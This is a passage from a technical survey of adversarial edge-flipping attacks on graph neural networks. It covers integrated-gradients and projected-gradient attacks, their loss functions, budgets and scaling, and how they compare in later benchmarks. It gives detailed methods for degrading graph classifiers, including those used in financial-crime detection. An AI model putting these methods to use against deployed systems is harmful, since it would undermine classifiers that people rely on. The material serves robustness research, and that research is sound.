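On any single graph, the gap of three to five nodes in a hundred could be luck. Across all three graphs, 14 of 300 nodes survived JSMA and 2 of 300 survived IG-JSMA, a difference that is unlikely to be chance. So the averaging helps, but plain JSMA had left little room for improvement. Wu and colleagues also don't state the budget for either test. A generous budget can hide bad choices, and a tighter one would have separated the methods better.

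For the third test they kept the weights fixed and compared the scores with the measured effects of deleting edges. They deleted each edge in one target's two-step neighbourhood in turn and recorded the change in the predicted class's probability. To measure a node's importance, they deleted all of its edges at once. Most edges had almost no effect. The plain gradient gave nearly every edge some importance and understated the importance of nodes, whereas the scores from integrated gradients with 20 steps closely matched the measured effects. This is the most direct evidence for the method, but it is a visual comparison for a single target. It also covers only deletions, while Wu and colleagues found that attacks prefer to add edges, and the scores for additions come from a path this test did not use.

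Integrated gradients is also used for its original purpose, explaining a model's predictions. StellarGraph, a software library for machine learning on graphs, includes a worked example that uses it to estimate which nodes and edges mattered to a GCN's prediction on Cora.

### All the edges move together

Completeness guarantees that the removal scores add up to the effect of deleting every edge in the graph, but a single score may differ from the effect of deleting that edge alone. Suppose the output is the product of two edges, $F = ab$, and both are present. Along the path from the all-zero reference, both have the value $\alpha$, so the slope for $a$ is $b = \alpha$, which averages 1/2 as $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1. The slope for $b$ is the same. The two scores add up to the total change of 1, but removing either edge alone takes the output from 1 to 0, so each score is half the true effect.

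This can put the edges in the wrong order. Let $F = ab + 0.6c$, where $c$ is a third edge that acts on its own.

| Edge removed | Integrated-gradients score | Plain gradient | Actual fall in output |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| $b$ | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| $c$ | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

An attacker who can flip one edge and relies on integrated gradients would remove $c$, doing 40% less damage than the best flip would. The plain gradient ranks the edges correctly here because it holds the other edges at their real values and the output is linear in each edge separately. Integrated gradients makes the opposite error when edges are redundant. If $F = a + b - ab$, either edge alone keeps the output at 1, so removing one changes nothing, yet each again scores 1/2.

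Products of this kind are common in a GCN. In the linear model, a paper $u$ two steps from the target $v$ influences it through a neighbour $a$, with weight $\hat{A}_{va}\hat{A}_{au}$. If we ignore changes in node degrees, deleting either link removes this influence, and integrated gradients splits the credit between the two links.

Additions have a different trouble, since the path leads through graphs that look nothing like the real one. The seven papers in the running example show the effect. Following the path from the all-one graph to the real one, and computing the integral closely instead of with a few steps, gives these scores for the two candidate edges:

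| Edge added | Plain gradient | Integrated gradients | Actual change in margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| $v$ to $x$ | −0.91 | −0.18 | −0.47 |
| $v$ to $z$ | −1.14 | −0.17 | −0.41 |

Integrated gradients ranks the edges correctly, unlike the plain gradient, but only by a small margin, and both of its scores are about two-fifths of the true effect. The slope for the edge from $v$ to $x$ shrinks from −0.91 in the real graph to −0.08 by the midpoint, where every absent edge exists at half strength and $v$ draws on all the papers at once.

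On a real citation network this dilution would be much stronger. The average Cora paper has four links and about 2,700 absent ones. With 20 steps, all but one of the gradients are computed on graphs where each absent link has a strength of at least 0.05, which adds up to at least 135 false links against four true ones. IG-JSMA still worked well in Wu and colleagues' tests, which suggests that dilution affects the order of the scores less than their size.

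Wu and colleagues justify the method partly on the grounds that integrated gradients approximate Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among the players. Sundararajan and colleagues are more careful. The usual Shapley method, which switches inputs one at a time and averages over every possible order, can give different answers. For the smaller of two inputs, $\min(x_1, x_2)$, with a reference of zero and real values of 1 and 3, integrated gradients credits the whole change to $x_1$, while the Shapley method splits it equally. Neither method helps with the product of two edges, where the Shapley method also gives each edge 1/2, because both share out a total and the attacker needs the effect of one particular flip. The path also causes problems outside graphs. Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues (2021), in *Guided Integrated Gradients*, report that on image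 models the method often gives noisy scores to regions unrelated to the predicted class, and they propose a path that adapts to the model.

Even exact scores for single flips would not account for how flips interact. Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and colleagues (2025), in *EvA*, sampled pairs of flips at the same node in Cora-ML. For each node, they found several pairs in which each flip alone moved the loss in one direction but both together moved it in the other. An attack that ranks all its flips once, on the original graph, cannot account for this. *Adversarial Attacks on Fairness of Graph Neural Networks* (2023) lists Wu and colleagues' method among gradient-based attacks and states as a proposition that such methods are not guaranteed to move the attacker's objective in the intended direction. Its own attack scores whole flips instead.

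### Cost, and sampling one edge at a time

The removal path takes little memory, because scaling down the existing edges keeps a sparse graph sparse. The addition path takes much more, because every pair of nodes has a link of some strength from the first step. On Cora, that means about 7 million matrix entries, which a modern computer can handle easily. On the Reddit graph from Li and colleagues' tests, a single gradient would take up about 217 gigabytes at four bytes per entry, and the attack needs one for every step.

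Liu, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Are Gradients on Graph Structure Reliable in Gray-box Attacks?*, objected to the method mainly because it needs so much computation. They wrote that it suits only evasion attacks on small graphs. That overstates the case, since Wu and colleagues retrained the GCN in their tests. But the objection about computation is fair for an attack on a whole graph that retrains its surrogate and scores every pair of nodes again after each flip.

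Their alternative, AtkSE, integrates over one edge at a time. For a candidate edge between $u$ and $v$ it holds the rest of the graph at its real values and computes

$$g_{uv} = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial L}{\partial A_{uv}}\,dA_{uv} \approx \lambda\sum_{s=1}^{1/\lambda}\left.\frac{\partial L}{\partial A_{uv}}\right|_{A_{uv}=s\lambda},$$

where $L$ is the attacker's loss. With $\lambda = 0.2$ there are five points between 0 and 1. This removes the path problem. For $F = ab$ with $b$ present, the slope for $a$ is 1 all the way, and the integral is 1, the correct answer. For any single edge, the exact integral is simply the loss with the edge minus the loss without it, and one extra run of the model would give that directly. The gradients pay off because one backward pass yields slopes for a whole batch of edges.

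Doing this for all 3.7 million pairs in Cora would still be too slow, so AtkSE first ranks the pairs by their plain gradient, drops those whose sign doesn't match a possible flip, and keeps the top 64. It processes these 16 at a time, so each flip takes 20 gradient evaluations. An edge whose plain gradient is near zero never reaches the second stage, even if flipping it would do a lot of damage. The 16 edges in a batch also change together, which brings back a small version of the path problem whenever two of them share a node. Liu and colleagues argue that this is rare because there are so many pairs to choose from. That is true of pairs drawn at random, but the pairs with the largest gradients may well cluster on a few nodes. *HyperAttack* (2023) uses a similar filter to attack networks whose links can join more than two nodes. It first selects links with a fast gradient, then ranks them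 by integrated gradients, using a target joined to every link and a target joined to none as its two references.

Liu and colleagues identify two other sources of error besides the discreteness of edges. The first is the surrogate's random starting weights. They retrained a surrogate 500 times from different starting weights and plotted the gradients of two edges in the same graph. One averaged about 0.007 and the other 0.004, and attacking the first did more damage, but the two distributions overlapped, so a single training run could rank them wrongly. The second is noise in the node features, which made the gradients fluctuate even when it was too slight to matter for classification. AtkSE therefore carries over part of the previous round's gradient at each flip and averages over five noisy copies of the features. Integrated gradients corrects neither error, because averaging along a path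 through one trained model doesn't remove errors specific to that model.

In the main experiment, the attacker changed 5% of a graph's edges without access to the victim model, which then trained on the altered graph. The table shows a GCN's accuracy on all unlabelled nodes, averaged over ten runs. The fourth row leaves out the one-edge integration.

| Attack | Cora | Cora-ML | Citeseer | PolBlogs |
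|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.7% | 84.0% | 69.9% | 95.4% |
| Metattack | 75.8% | 76.2% | 60.4% | 75.8% |
| AtkSE | 73.7% | 74.0% | 59.5% | 71.5% |
| AtkSE without one-edge integration | 74.6% | 75.3% | 60.4% | 72.4% |

Integrating over the flip lowered the GCN's accuracy by a further 0.9 to 1.3 percentage points. On GraphSAGE, a GNN unlike the surrogate, it lowered accuracy by as much as 2.0 points on PolBlogs but raised it very slightly on Cora-ML. Liu and colleagues judged that carrying over earlier gradients helped most overall. They did not run the integrated-gradients attack itself, so the experiment doesn't show how much its path problem weakens the attack in practice.

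## How does the projected-gradient attack work?

The integrated-gradients attack ranks every flip once, on the original graph, and the attacker then works down that fixed list. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Topology Attack and Defense for Graph Neural Networks*, also computed gradients on graphs with fractional edges, but used them to search for a set of flips. Their projected-gradient attack gives every possible flip a value between 0 and 1, adjusts all the values together over a couple of hundred steps, and converts them into whole flips only at the end. Earlier papers, including one by Dai and colleagues, had suggested that ordinary continuous optimisation doesn't directly apply to adding and deleting edges.

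### From whole flips to fractions

A symmetric table $S$, with one row and one column per node, records the attacker's choices. The entry $S_{ij}$ is 1 if the attacker flips the pair $i$ and $j$, and 0 if not. The changed graph is

$$A' = A + C \circ S, \qquad C = J - 2A,$$

where $\circ$ multiplies two tables entry by entry and $J$ is again the matrix with a 1 for every pair of nodes. $C$ holds 1 where an edge is missing and −1 where one exists, so a flip adds a missing edge or removes an existing one.

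The graph is undirected, so $S$ lists each pair of nodes twice, and a list $s$ with one entry per pair is enough. For Cora the list has 3,665,278 entries. Xu and colleagues allowed flips equal to 5% of the existing edges, or about 271 on Cora. The number of ways to pick 271 pairs from that list has more than 1,200 digits, which is too many to try them all. Greedy attacks choose one flip at a time instead. Xu and colleagues let each entry of $s$ take any value from 0 to 1, a step called relaxation.

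The GCN's formula works with fractional values of $s$ without modification. An entry of 0.3 gives a missing edge a weight of 0.3 and reduces an existing edge's weight to 0.7. Node degrees become sums of edge weights. The loss then varies continuously with $s$, so an attacker can follow its gradient.

### What the attack minimises

The relaxed problem is

$$\min_{s}\ \sum_{i \in V} f_i(s) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_j s_j \le \Delta, \quad 0 \le s_j \le 1,$$

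where $V$ is the set of all nodes, $\Delta$ is the budget, and $f_i$ falls as the prediction for node $i$ gets worse. Xu and colleagues tried two versions of $f_i$. Let $Z_{ic}$ be the probability the model gives to class $c$ for node $i$, and $y_i$ the node's class. The first version is the negative cross-entropy, $\ln Z_{i,y_i}$. The other is a clipped margin, which they adapted from Carlini and Wagner's attacks on image classifiers:

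$$f_i = \max\left\{ Z_{i,y_i} - \max_{c \ne y_i} Z_{i,c},\ -\kappa \right\}.$$

The difference inside the braces is the node's margin, measured in probabilities. The threshold $\kappa \ge 0$ sets how far past the boundary the attacker pushes a node. With $\kappa = 0$, the loss stops falling as soon as the model picks a wrong class. With $\kappa = 0.2$, it keeps falling until the wrong class leads by 0.2. Once the loss stops falling, the node contributes no gradient, and the attack can use its flips elsewhere.

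Unlike Nettack and the one-target form of FGA, this attack sums over nodes. One edge can affect the predictions of many nodes, and its gradient adds up all those effects. If a flip lowers one paper's margin by 0.3 and raises another's by 0.4, the sum gets worse for the attacker, even though an attacker targeting only the first paper would choose that flip. Several later studies turn the projected-gradient attack into a one-node attack by reducing the sum to a single term.

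Xu and colleagues also describe a targeted version, which restricts which edges can be flipped but keeps the same sum. It requires $S_{i\cdot} = 0$, a row of zeros, for every node $i$ that is not a target. Taken literally, this is too strict. Because $S$ is symmetric, the rule also prevents flips between targets and non-targets, so an attacker with one target could flip nothing. The intended rule must be that every flip has at least one end at a target, which matches their description in words. They ran no targeted experiments in that paper.

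### The gradient step and the projection

Each step moves $s$ a little way down the slope of the total loss $f$ and then repairs any violation of the budget:

$$s^{(t)} = \Pi\left[\,s^{(t-1)} - \eta_t \nabla f\left(s^{(t-1)}\right)\right].$$

Here $\eta_t$ is the step size, which was $200/\sqrt{t}$ in an experiment with 200 steps. The projection $\Pi$ replaces a list that breaks the constraints with the nearest list that satisfies them.

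The projection first clips every entry of $a$, the list produced by the gradient step, to the range from 0 to 1. If the clipped total is within the budget, the clipped list is the answer. Otherwise, the projection subtracts the same amount $\mu$ from every entry of $a$ before clipping, with $\mu$ chosen so that the total equals the budget. This shift follows from the method of Lagrange multipliers, since minimising $\tfrac12(s_j - a_j)^2 + \mu s_j$ for each entry gives $s_j = a_j - \mu$ before clipping.

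Suppose a gradient step leaves three candidate flips at $a = (0.9, 0.7, 0.2)$ and the budget is 1. The values total 1.8, so the projection subtracts 0.3 from each, giving $(0.6, 0.4, -0.1)$, and clips the negative entry to 0. The result is $(0.6, 0.4, 0)$, which totals 1. Subtracting the same amount from every value removes weak candidates completely. Dividing all three values by 1.8 would also meet the budget, but it would leave the weakest flip at 0.11 and end further from $a$.

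With millions of entries, a computer finds $\mu$ by bisection. The total never rises as $\mu$ grows, so the right value lies between one that is too small and one that is too large. In the example, Xu and colleagues' starting interval runs from −0.8 to 0.9. The midpoint, 0.05, gives a total of 1.65, so $\mu$ must be larger. The next midpoint, 0.475, gives 0.65, so $\mu$ must be smaller. The third, 0.2625, gives 1.075. Eleven halvings are enough to find $\mu$ to within 0.001.

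Repeated steps can correct ranking errors from a single gradient. In the earlier example of paper $v$, the plain gradient ranks a link to the isolated paper $z$ above a link to $x$, although the link to $x$ does more damage. The first step therefore raises the value for $z$ more. But as that value rises, so does the degree of $z$, and the slope for $z$ shrinks faster than the slope for $x$. If these two links are the only candidates and the budget is one flip, the margin is lowest when the values are about 0.6 for $x$ and 0.4 for $z$, so the search ends with $x$ ranked above $z$.

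### Back to whole flips

The values in $s$ can be fractions, but a citation is either present or absent, so Xu and colleagues treat each value as a probability and flip each pair at random with that probability. They repeat the draw 20 times, discard any draw that exceeds the budget, and keep the one that does the most damage. The list $(0.6, 0.4, 0)$, whose first two entries are for the links from $v$ to $x$ and $z$, gives four possible outcomes.

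| Links added | Chance | Margin of $v$ |
|---|---|---|
| $x$ only | 36% | 0.62 |
| $z$ only | 16% | 0.68 |
| neither | 24% | 1.09 |
| both | 24% | over budget |

The projection limits only the average number of flips, so a single draw exceeds the budget 24% of the time. Among 20 draws, there is a more than 99.9% chance that at least one adds only $x$, the better of the two flips. With a budget in the hundreds, up to about half of the draws can exceed it, which still leaves plenty to choose from.

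The fractional graph has a margin of 0.52, which neither single flip can reach. Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2023), in *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, call this difference the relaxation gap and list it and poor scaling as the method's main drawbacks. The search can settle on a mixture of flips that looks strong only because the flips are fractional. The method does not guarantee that the best whole flips are close to the best fractional ones.

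### The 2019 results

Xu and colleagues tested the attack on the standard Cora and Citeseer graphs, with 1,000 test papers each and five different splits. The GCN's weights stayed fixed, and the attacker could flip a number of node pairs equal to up to 5% of the graph's edge count. The table gives the share of test papers that the model misclassified.

| Attack on the fixed model | Cora | Citeseer |
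|---|---|---|
| None | 18.2% | 28.9% |
| Random links between classes, random deletions within them | 18.9% | 29.8% |
| Metattack (Meta-Self variant) | 22.7% | 31.2% |
| Greedy gradient attack | 25.2% | 34.6% |
| Projected gradient, cross-entropy | 28.0% | 36.0% |
| Projected gradient, clipped margin | 27.8% | 37.1% |

On Cora the attack caused the model to misclassify about 98 more papers out of every 1,000. Its lead over Metattack overstates its advantage, because Metattack chooses its flips for a model that will retrain, and here the model did not. Xu and colleagues say the fair comparison is the greedy attack, which is Metattack without the retraining. The projected-gradient attack beat the greedy attack by 2.8 points on Cora and by between 1.4 and 2.5 points on Citeseer. Neither loss function was better on both graphs.

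### Attacking a model that retrains

For poisoning, Xu and colleagues set up a contest between the attacker and the model:

$$\min_{s}\ \max_{W}\ \sum_{i \in V} f_i(s, W).$$

Training on the changed graph adjusts the model's weights $W$ to raise the sum, while the attacker adjusts $s$ to lower it. The min-max attack alternates between the two. In the experiments, each round consisted of 20 training steps, then one projected-gradient step by the attacker with the new weights held fixed. At the end, random sampling again produced the whole flips.

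This takes much less computation than Metattack, which differentiates through the whole of training, but it ignores how an edge flip changes the weights. That would be harmless if the model always trained to convergence on the same sum that the attacker minimises. In practice, a GCN on Cora trains on 140 labelled papers and the attacker targets the others, so the two sums differ.

Against weights retrained in this way, the min-max attack performed about as well as Metattack. On Cora, it produced 30.8% misclassification with cross-entropy and 30.5% with the clipped margin, compared with Metattack's 29.6%. On Citeseer, the figures were 37.5% and 39.6%, compared with 39.7%. Xu and colleagues warned that the alternating procedure may leave the weights poorly trained, which would add errors that the attack did not cause. On the fixed model, the min-max attack was 1.6 to 2.4 points weaker than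 the plain version.

Mujkanovic and colleagues report that the alternating method is weaker than running an evasion attack on a fixed model and then training on the resulting graph. Their method, Meta-PGD, combines Xu and colleagues' relaxation and projection with Metattack's gradients, which do account for training. They found that it was often stronger than Metattack.

### Graphs too large to store

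This attack needs a gradient for every possible edge, like the addition path of the integrated-gradients attack, so its memory use grows with the square of the number of nodes. Geisler, Schmidt and colleagues (2021) estimate in *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale* that such an attack needs around 20 GB of memory on PubMed, a citation network of 19,717 papers, and a billion gigabytes on the largest graph in their tests, which has 111 million papers.

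Projected randomized block coordinate descent (PR-BCD) searches a small random sample of the node pairs at a time and keeps refreshing the sample.

1. Draw a block of pairs at random. The block must hold more pairs than the budget allows flips.
2. Compute gradients for those pairs only, take a step, and project onto the budget as before.
3. Replace every pair whose value the projection has cut to 0 with a new random pair. If more than half the block is still above 0, drop the weakest until half is free.
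4. After a set number of rounds, stop replacing pairs and continue with the ordinary steps, keeping the best result so far.
5. Draw whole flips at random, as Xu and colleagues do.

The common shift in the projection makes step 3 possible by setting weak candidates to exactly 0, which marks them for replacement. The memory needed beyond that of the GNN itself now grows with the block size instead of the number of pairs. If the block contains every pair and nothing is replaced, the method is almost the same as the original attack.

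Searching random blocks can work even though the attack never checks most possible edges, of which a network with 2.4 million nodes has nearly three trillion. Many different flips can do similar damage, and the attacker needs only enough good ones. On Cora-ML, with flips equal to 10% of the edges, the block-wise attack cut a GCN's accuracy from 82.7% to 64.5%, compared with 66.2% for the original attack. On a network of 2.4 million products, flipping about 2% of the edges pushed accuracy below 60%, roughly the accuracy of a neural network that ignores the edges. Block size mattered more on large graphs, though extra rounds made up for some of the loss from using smaller blocks.

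Geisler and colleagues also built a version that attacks a single node and samples only that node's possible links. On a citation network of about 169,000 papers, with a budget equal to a quarter of each target's links, it caused a GCN to misclassify 92% of targets. The attack by Li and colleagues that stores only a neighbourhood caused 58% to be misclassified. Part of the difference comes from attacking the GCN directly, since Li and colleagues' method uses a linear surrogate.

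### A loss that spends the budget well

Geisler and colleagues first noticed a problem with cross-entropy when the loss kept rising during an attack but accuracy didn't fall. In some runs, accuracy recovered almost to its original level. The cause was cross-entropy's bias towards nodes that are already misclassified, which Peng and Xu later described.

In *Towards Reasonable Budget Allocation in Untargeted Graph Structure Attacks via Gradient Debias*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2023), the group behind AtkSE, traced this to the logarithm in the loss. The slope of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the true class's probability, has size $1/p$, so a node at 0.1 gets a weight of 10 and a node at 0.4 gets 2.5. Each successful flip lowers $p$ and so raises the node's weight. Their attack, GraD, multiplies each node's gradient by $p$ to cancel the weight, which is the same as minimising the sum of the probabilities.

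The clipped margin has the opposite fault. Geisler and colleagues applied it to the raw scores with $\kappa = 0$ and found that its gradient is zero for misclassified nodes but equally large for all the others, so the attack can waste flips on nodes whose margins are too large to overcome. They proposed minimising the hyperbolic tangent of the score margin, $\tanh(m)$, which is steepest at $m = 0$ and flattens on both sides. For a two-class model, the table shows the size of each loss's gradient with respect to a node's score margin.

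| Probability of true class | Cross-entropy | Clipped score margin | Tanh margin | Probability (GraD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (misclassified) | 0.90 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| 0.6 (close to the boundary) | 0.40 | 1 | 0.85 | 0.24 |
| 0.9 (secure) | 0.10 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.09 |

Only the last two columns peak at the node that one more flip might cause to be misclassified. The functions in those columns are also nearly the same. With two classes, the margin in probabilities equals $\tanh(m/2)$, and the probability of the true class is $\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\tanh(m/2)$. Xu and colleagues defined their margin in probabilities, so their formula gives a loss of this shape when $\kappa = 1$, which switches the clipping off.

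Clipping also causes a problem when combined with the projection. Once a node is past the threshold, the flips that pushed it there receive no more gradient, but the projection still subtracts $\mu$ from them at every step. A flip with a value of 0.4 that loses 0.05 per step reaches zero after eight steps, and the model classifies the node correctly again. Geisler and colleagues saw accuracy oscillate for this reason. A positive $\kappa$ gives the node some margin before it is classified correctly again, but the flips still shrink.

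The choice of loss affected the attack's strength more than the choice between projected gradients and greedy search did in Xu and colleagues' tests. On Cora-ML, with flips equal to 5% of the edges, Geisler and colleagues' projected-gradient attack cut a GCN's accuracy from 82.7% to 78.4% with the clipped margin, 76.7% with cross-entropy and 72.6% with the tanh margin. With flips equal to 10%, accuracy fell to 75.1%, 72.0% and 66.2%, respectively. On some architectures built to resist attack, though, cross-entropy was slightly more effective than the tanh margin.

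GraD flips edges greedily instead of projecting, and attacks a model that retrains. With 5% of the edges changed, it cut a GCN's accuracy to 71.4% on Cora and 55.8% on Citeseer, 2.3 and 3.7 points lower than the AtkSE attack did. It also beat AtkSE on PolBlogs, but not on Cora-ML.

These corrections matter only when several targets share a budget. For a single target, Mujkanovic and colleagues recommend the plain margin in raw scores. A cluster of targets falls between the case of a single target and that of many separate targets. Geisler and colleagues proved that a loss with the right shape leads to the best attack, but their proof assumes that no two attacked nodes draw on the same part of the graph. They justify this assumption for large graphs and small budgets, where such overlap is rare. The assumption fails in a cluster because the targets are close enough to overlap.

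### Where to start and how to round

Xu and colleagues do not specify the starting values. A search that starts with no flips can miss links that work only in combination. Suppose an attacker links $v$ to some paper $u$, and $u$ to a paper in the wrong class, and neither link has any effect alone, so that the loss is $-s_1 s_2$. At $(0, 0)$ both slopes are zero, so the search never moves. At $(0.1, 0.1)$ both slopes are −0.1, and the steps raise both values to 1. This may be one reason Mujkanovic and colleagues found that Meta-PGD sometimes improves when it starts from another attack's altered graph. They also advise tuning the step size and the number of steps, and clipping very large gradients. When an attack on a fixed model works for only one random seed after retraining, they train several surrogates and pick one at random for each step.

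For rounding, Geisler and colleagues replace the first of the 20 random draws with the $\Delta$ largest values, which guarantees at least one valid answer and usually strengthens the attack. *On the Stability of Graph Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) drops random sampling and keeps the largest entries. Its attack, Prob-PGD, maximises a quantity that depends on the network's filter and the statistics of the input data, instead of a classification loss.

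*Attack by Unlearning* (2026) replaces the projection during the search with a sigmoid, a function that maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and enforces the constraints once, at the end. The paper argues that standard projected gradient descent rounds at every step, so an edge that moves from 0 to 0.2 falls back to 0 and never accumulates weight. That objection is fair for methods that round at every step, but Xu and colleagues' projection keeps fractions and resets a value of 0.2 to 0 only if the shift $\mu$ is at least that large.

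Other recent work changes what the fractions represent. *Robust Graph Fine-Tuning with Adversarial Graph Prompting* (2026) introduces JointPGD, which updates edges and node features together and draws the edge flips at random after the last step. *Towards Adversarially Robust Multigraph Neural Networks for Financial Crime Analysis* (2026) applies the idea to networks where several edges can join the same two nodes. The attacker moves one end of an existing edge to a new node. Each edge has a probability of moving and a row of scores for the nodes it might move to. Gradient descent adjusts the probabilities and scores together, and sampling then determines which edges move and where.

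All of these still use the gradient. Because gradients can miss how flips interact, Akhondzadeh and colleagues instead search over whole flips with an evolutionary algorithm. The relaxed search accounts for these interactions better than a ranking made once on the original graph, because it recomputes its gradients while other flips are partly in place. But it can still settle in a poor local optimum, and the random draws at the end rarely help it escape.

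### The smallest budget that works

A paper with two citations may need one flip and a well-connected one may need ten, so a fixed budget fails on the second or wastes flips on the first. In *Minimum Topology Attacks for Graph Neural Networks*, Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2023) instead looked for the fewest flips that change one target's predicted class. Their attack, MiBTack, edits only the target's own links.

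MiBTack alternates between updating the perturbation and updating its budget. It takes a gradient step on the target's margin, projects the result onto the current budget, then turns every value above 0 into a whole flip and checks the model's prediction. If the prediction is wrong, the budget shrinks by at least one flip; otherwise, it grows by at least one. The search repeatedly crosses the decision boundary in shrinking steps and settles near the smallest budget that makes the model misclassify the target.

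MiBTack's projection limits the number of values above 0, whereas Xu and colleagues' limits their total. It finds the largest value that must be removed, subtracts it from every value and sets negative results to 0. With a budget of 1, it subtracts 0.7 from each value in $(0.9, 0.7, 0.2)$, leaving $(0.2, 0, 0)$. Rounding up then gives exactly one flip, so the result can't exceed the budget. Zhang and colleagues also changed the starting point. The margin's gradient initially points towards the strongest rival class, which isn't always the easiest to reach, so MiBTack first tries one step towards each wrong class and starts with the one that lowers the margin most.

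The table gives the total number of flips that MiBTack needed against a GCN, and the number it needed when a greedy search replaced the projected-gradient part. Both versions attacked 250 random nodes on each of four graphs, and the GCN misclassified all of them.

| Version | Cora | Citeseer | PolBlogs | PubMed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy search | 385 | 484 | 2,038 | 357 |
| MiBTack | 330 | 444 | 1,961 | 348 |

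The attack needed an average of 1.3 flips per target on Cora and 7.8 on PolBlogs. It used 14% fewer flips than greedy search on Cora but under 4% fewer on PolBlogs and PubMed, so searching over combinations may offer little further gain for a single target. Retraining the model on the altered graph undid some of these attacks, since they stop right at the decision boundary. Zhang and colleagues avoided this by making the model misclassify the target by a wider margin, which required more flips.

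They also use the smallest budget as a measure of how robust each node is. This budget rises with the node's number of links, as expected, but for many nodes it was less than half the number of neighbours. It is an upper bound, because the search can miss a smaller set of flips. It is also measured for one target on an otherwise unchanged graph, so it may differ if the attacker has already changed the links of a neighbouring target.

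## How strong are the two attacks in fair tests and against defences?

In 2019 the integrated-gradients attack made a GCN misclassify almost every target on the citation networks, and the projected-gradient attack raised a GCN's error rate on Cora by about ten percentage points. Two studies from 2026, one of each attack, tested them under conditions that the attacks' designers did not choose. In both studies, the attack did worse than older or simpler rivals.

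### The 2026 benchmark

Earlier papers used different data splits, model settings and targets, so their results are hard to compare. In May 2026 Ngo and colleagues published a benchmark that runs seven attacks under the same conditions. The attacks are Nettack, FGA, the projected-gradient attack, its block-wise version PR-BCD, Li and colleagues' neighbourhood attack (SGA), GOttack (which narrows the search using recurring patterns of links around nodes), and a simple baseline that uses no model. The baseline chooses at random between adding and removing a link. To add one, it samples some nodes and links the target to the one with the most links. The benchmark does not include the integrated-gradients attack.

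The study tested the attacks on four undefended GNNs and nine defended ones, using six graphs. It used about 453,000 training runs, more than three-quarters of them to tune each model's settings on validation data, as a careful practitioner would before using a model.

Each test used 50 targets that the model had classified correctly: the ten with the most edges, the ten with the fewest, the ten with the highest margins, the ten with the lowest, and ten chosen at random. The attacker could flip one to five edges per target, and knew the graph and training labels but not the victim's weights. Every attack started from an unaltered copy of the graph. There were five data splits and three training runs per split, so each success rate is a share of 750 attacks. The table gives the percentage of targets that a GCN misclassified on Cora after retraining on the altered graph.

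| Attack | 1 flip | 2 flips | 3 flips | 4 flips | 5 flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple baseline | 15.5 | 23.3 | 30.3 | 33.5 | 34.7 |
| Projected gradient | 31.7 | 48.8 | 55.6 | 59.3 | 58.5 |
| PR-BCD | 32.8 | 53.9 | 57.6 | 60.7 | 63.7 |
| FGA | 30.0 | 50.0 | 56.3 | 60.5 | 65.1 |
| Nettack | 33.5 | 51.9 | 58.7 | 62.1 | 63.1 |

The gaps between the four serious attacks are mostly no larger than the variation between runs, which has a standard deviation of about three to six points. The pattern is clearer across all three citation networks and all four undefended models, where Nettack had the best average rank, 1.64 out of seven, and FGA came second with 3.10. The projected-gradient attack's average rank was between 4.9 and 6.0 for every model, with or without retraining. So FGA, which uses the plain gradient that both 2019 attacks were designed to improve on, beat the projected-gradient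 attack on single targets.

On PubMed, the projected-gradient attack was much weaker than Nettack. With five flips, it made the retrained GCN misclassify 45.5% of targets, against 58.4% for Nettack. Going from two flips to three barely raised its rate (40.7% to 40.9%), while Nettack kept gaining, which suggests that the projected-gradient search misses good flips. One possible cause is the step size, which Mujkanovic and colleagues advise tuning. The attack was also slow, taking 69 minutes to attack 50 PubMed targets with one flip each, compared with 7 minutes for Nettack and 14 seconds for FGA.

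The order changes on graphs where most links join nodes of different classes. On the two such graphs that Ngo and colleagues used, both made of Wikipedia pages, FGA ranked first and Nettack second to last. On one of them, Squirrel, a single flip made a fixed GCN misclassify 69.9% of targets when chosen by PR-BCD, 62.4% by FGA, 47.7% by the projected-gradient attack and 1.9% by Nettack. Nettack's lead therefore seems to depend on homophily, though the benchmark doesn't isolate the reason.

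The results on a network of 169,343 papers also suggest that an attack that fits its flips closely to one model can lose much of its advantage on another. The projected-gradient attack and FGA ran out of memory. With five flips, SGA made a GCN misclassify 58.7% of targets and PR-BCD only 39.3%. Geisler and colleagues had found PR-BCD stronger than SGA on a graph of this size, but they attacked the GCN itself, with a budget that grew with the target's number of links. The benchmark's PR-BCD attacked a stand-in GCN with a fixed budget.

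The benchmark doesn't rank attacks on a whole graph, the task Xu and colleagues designed the projected-gradient attack for. The evidence for that task still comes from separate comparisons in which each group tested its own method, such as those by Xu, Geisler and Liu and their colleagues. A poor rank for single targets doesn't contradict those results. With one flip and one target, there is no combination of flips to search for, and an attack that scores every flip exactly on a good surrogate leaves little room for improvement.

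### Integrated gradients with features only

*A Separation Principle for Adversarial Attacks and Defense of Graph Neural Networks* (Mafi, Jafarpour and Pirani, October 2026) compared the integrated-gradients attack with Nettack and its own method, SepAttack, on attacks that flip only words. Each graph had 40 correctly classified targets, and the tests used five random seeds, so each success rate comes from 200 attacks. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded on Cora when the attacker changed the target's own words.

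| Attack | 1 word | 2 words | 3 words | 4 words | 5 words | Time per target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 3.5 | 6.0 | 10.0 | 12.5 | 13.0 | 154 s |
| Nettack | 8.0 | 15.0 | 17.5 | 18.5 | 19.5 | 0.35 s |
| SepAttack | 13.0 | 17.5 | 20.0 | 22.0 | 23.0 | 0.005 s |

SepAttack starts from the linear model. A change $\Delta X$ to the features shifts the target's scores by row $t$ of $\hat{A}^2\,\Delta X\,W$. Mafi and colleagues consider changes of the form $\Delta X = \sqrt{\gamma}\,v\,w^\top$, where $v$ says how much to change each node, $w$ says which features to change, both have length 1, and $\gamma$ is the budget. The rival class $c'$ then gains on the true class $c^*$ by

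$$\sqrt{\gamma}\,\left(\sum_u [\hat{A}^2]_{tu}\,v_u\right)\left(\sum_i w_i\,(W_{ic'} - W_{ic^*})\right).$$

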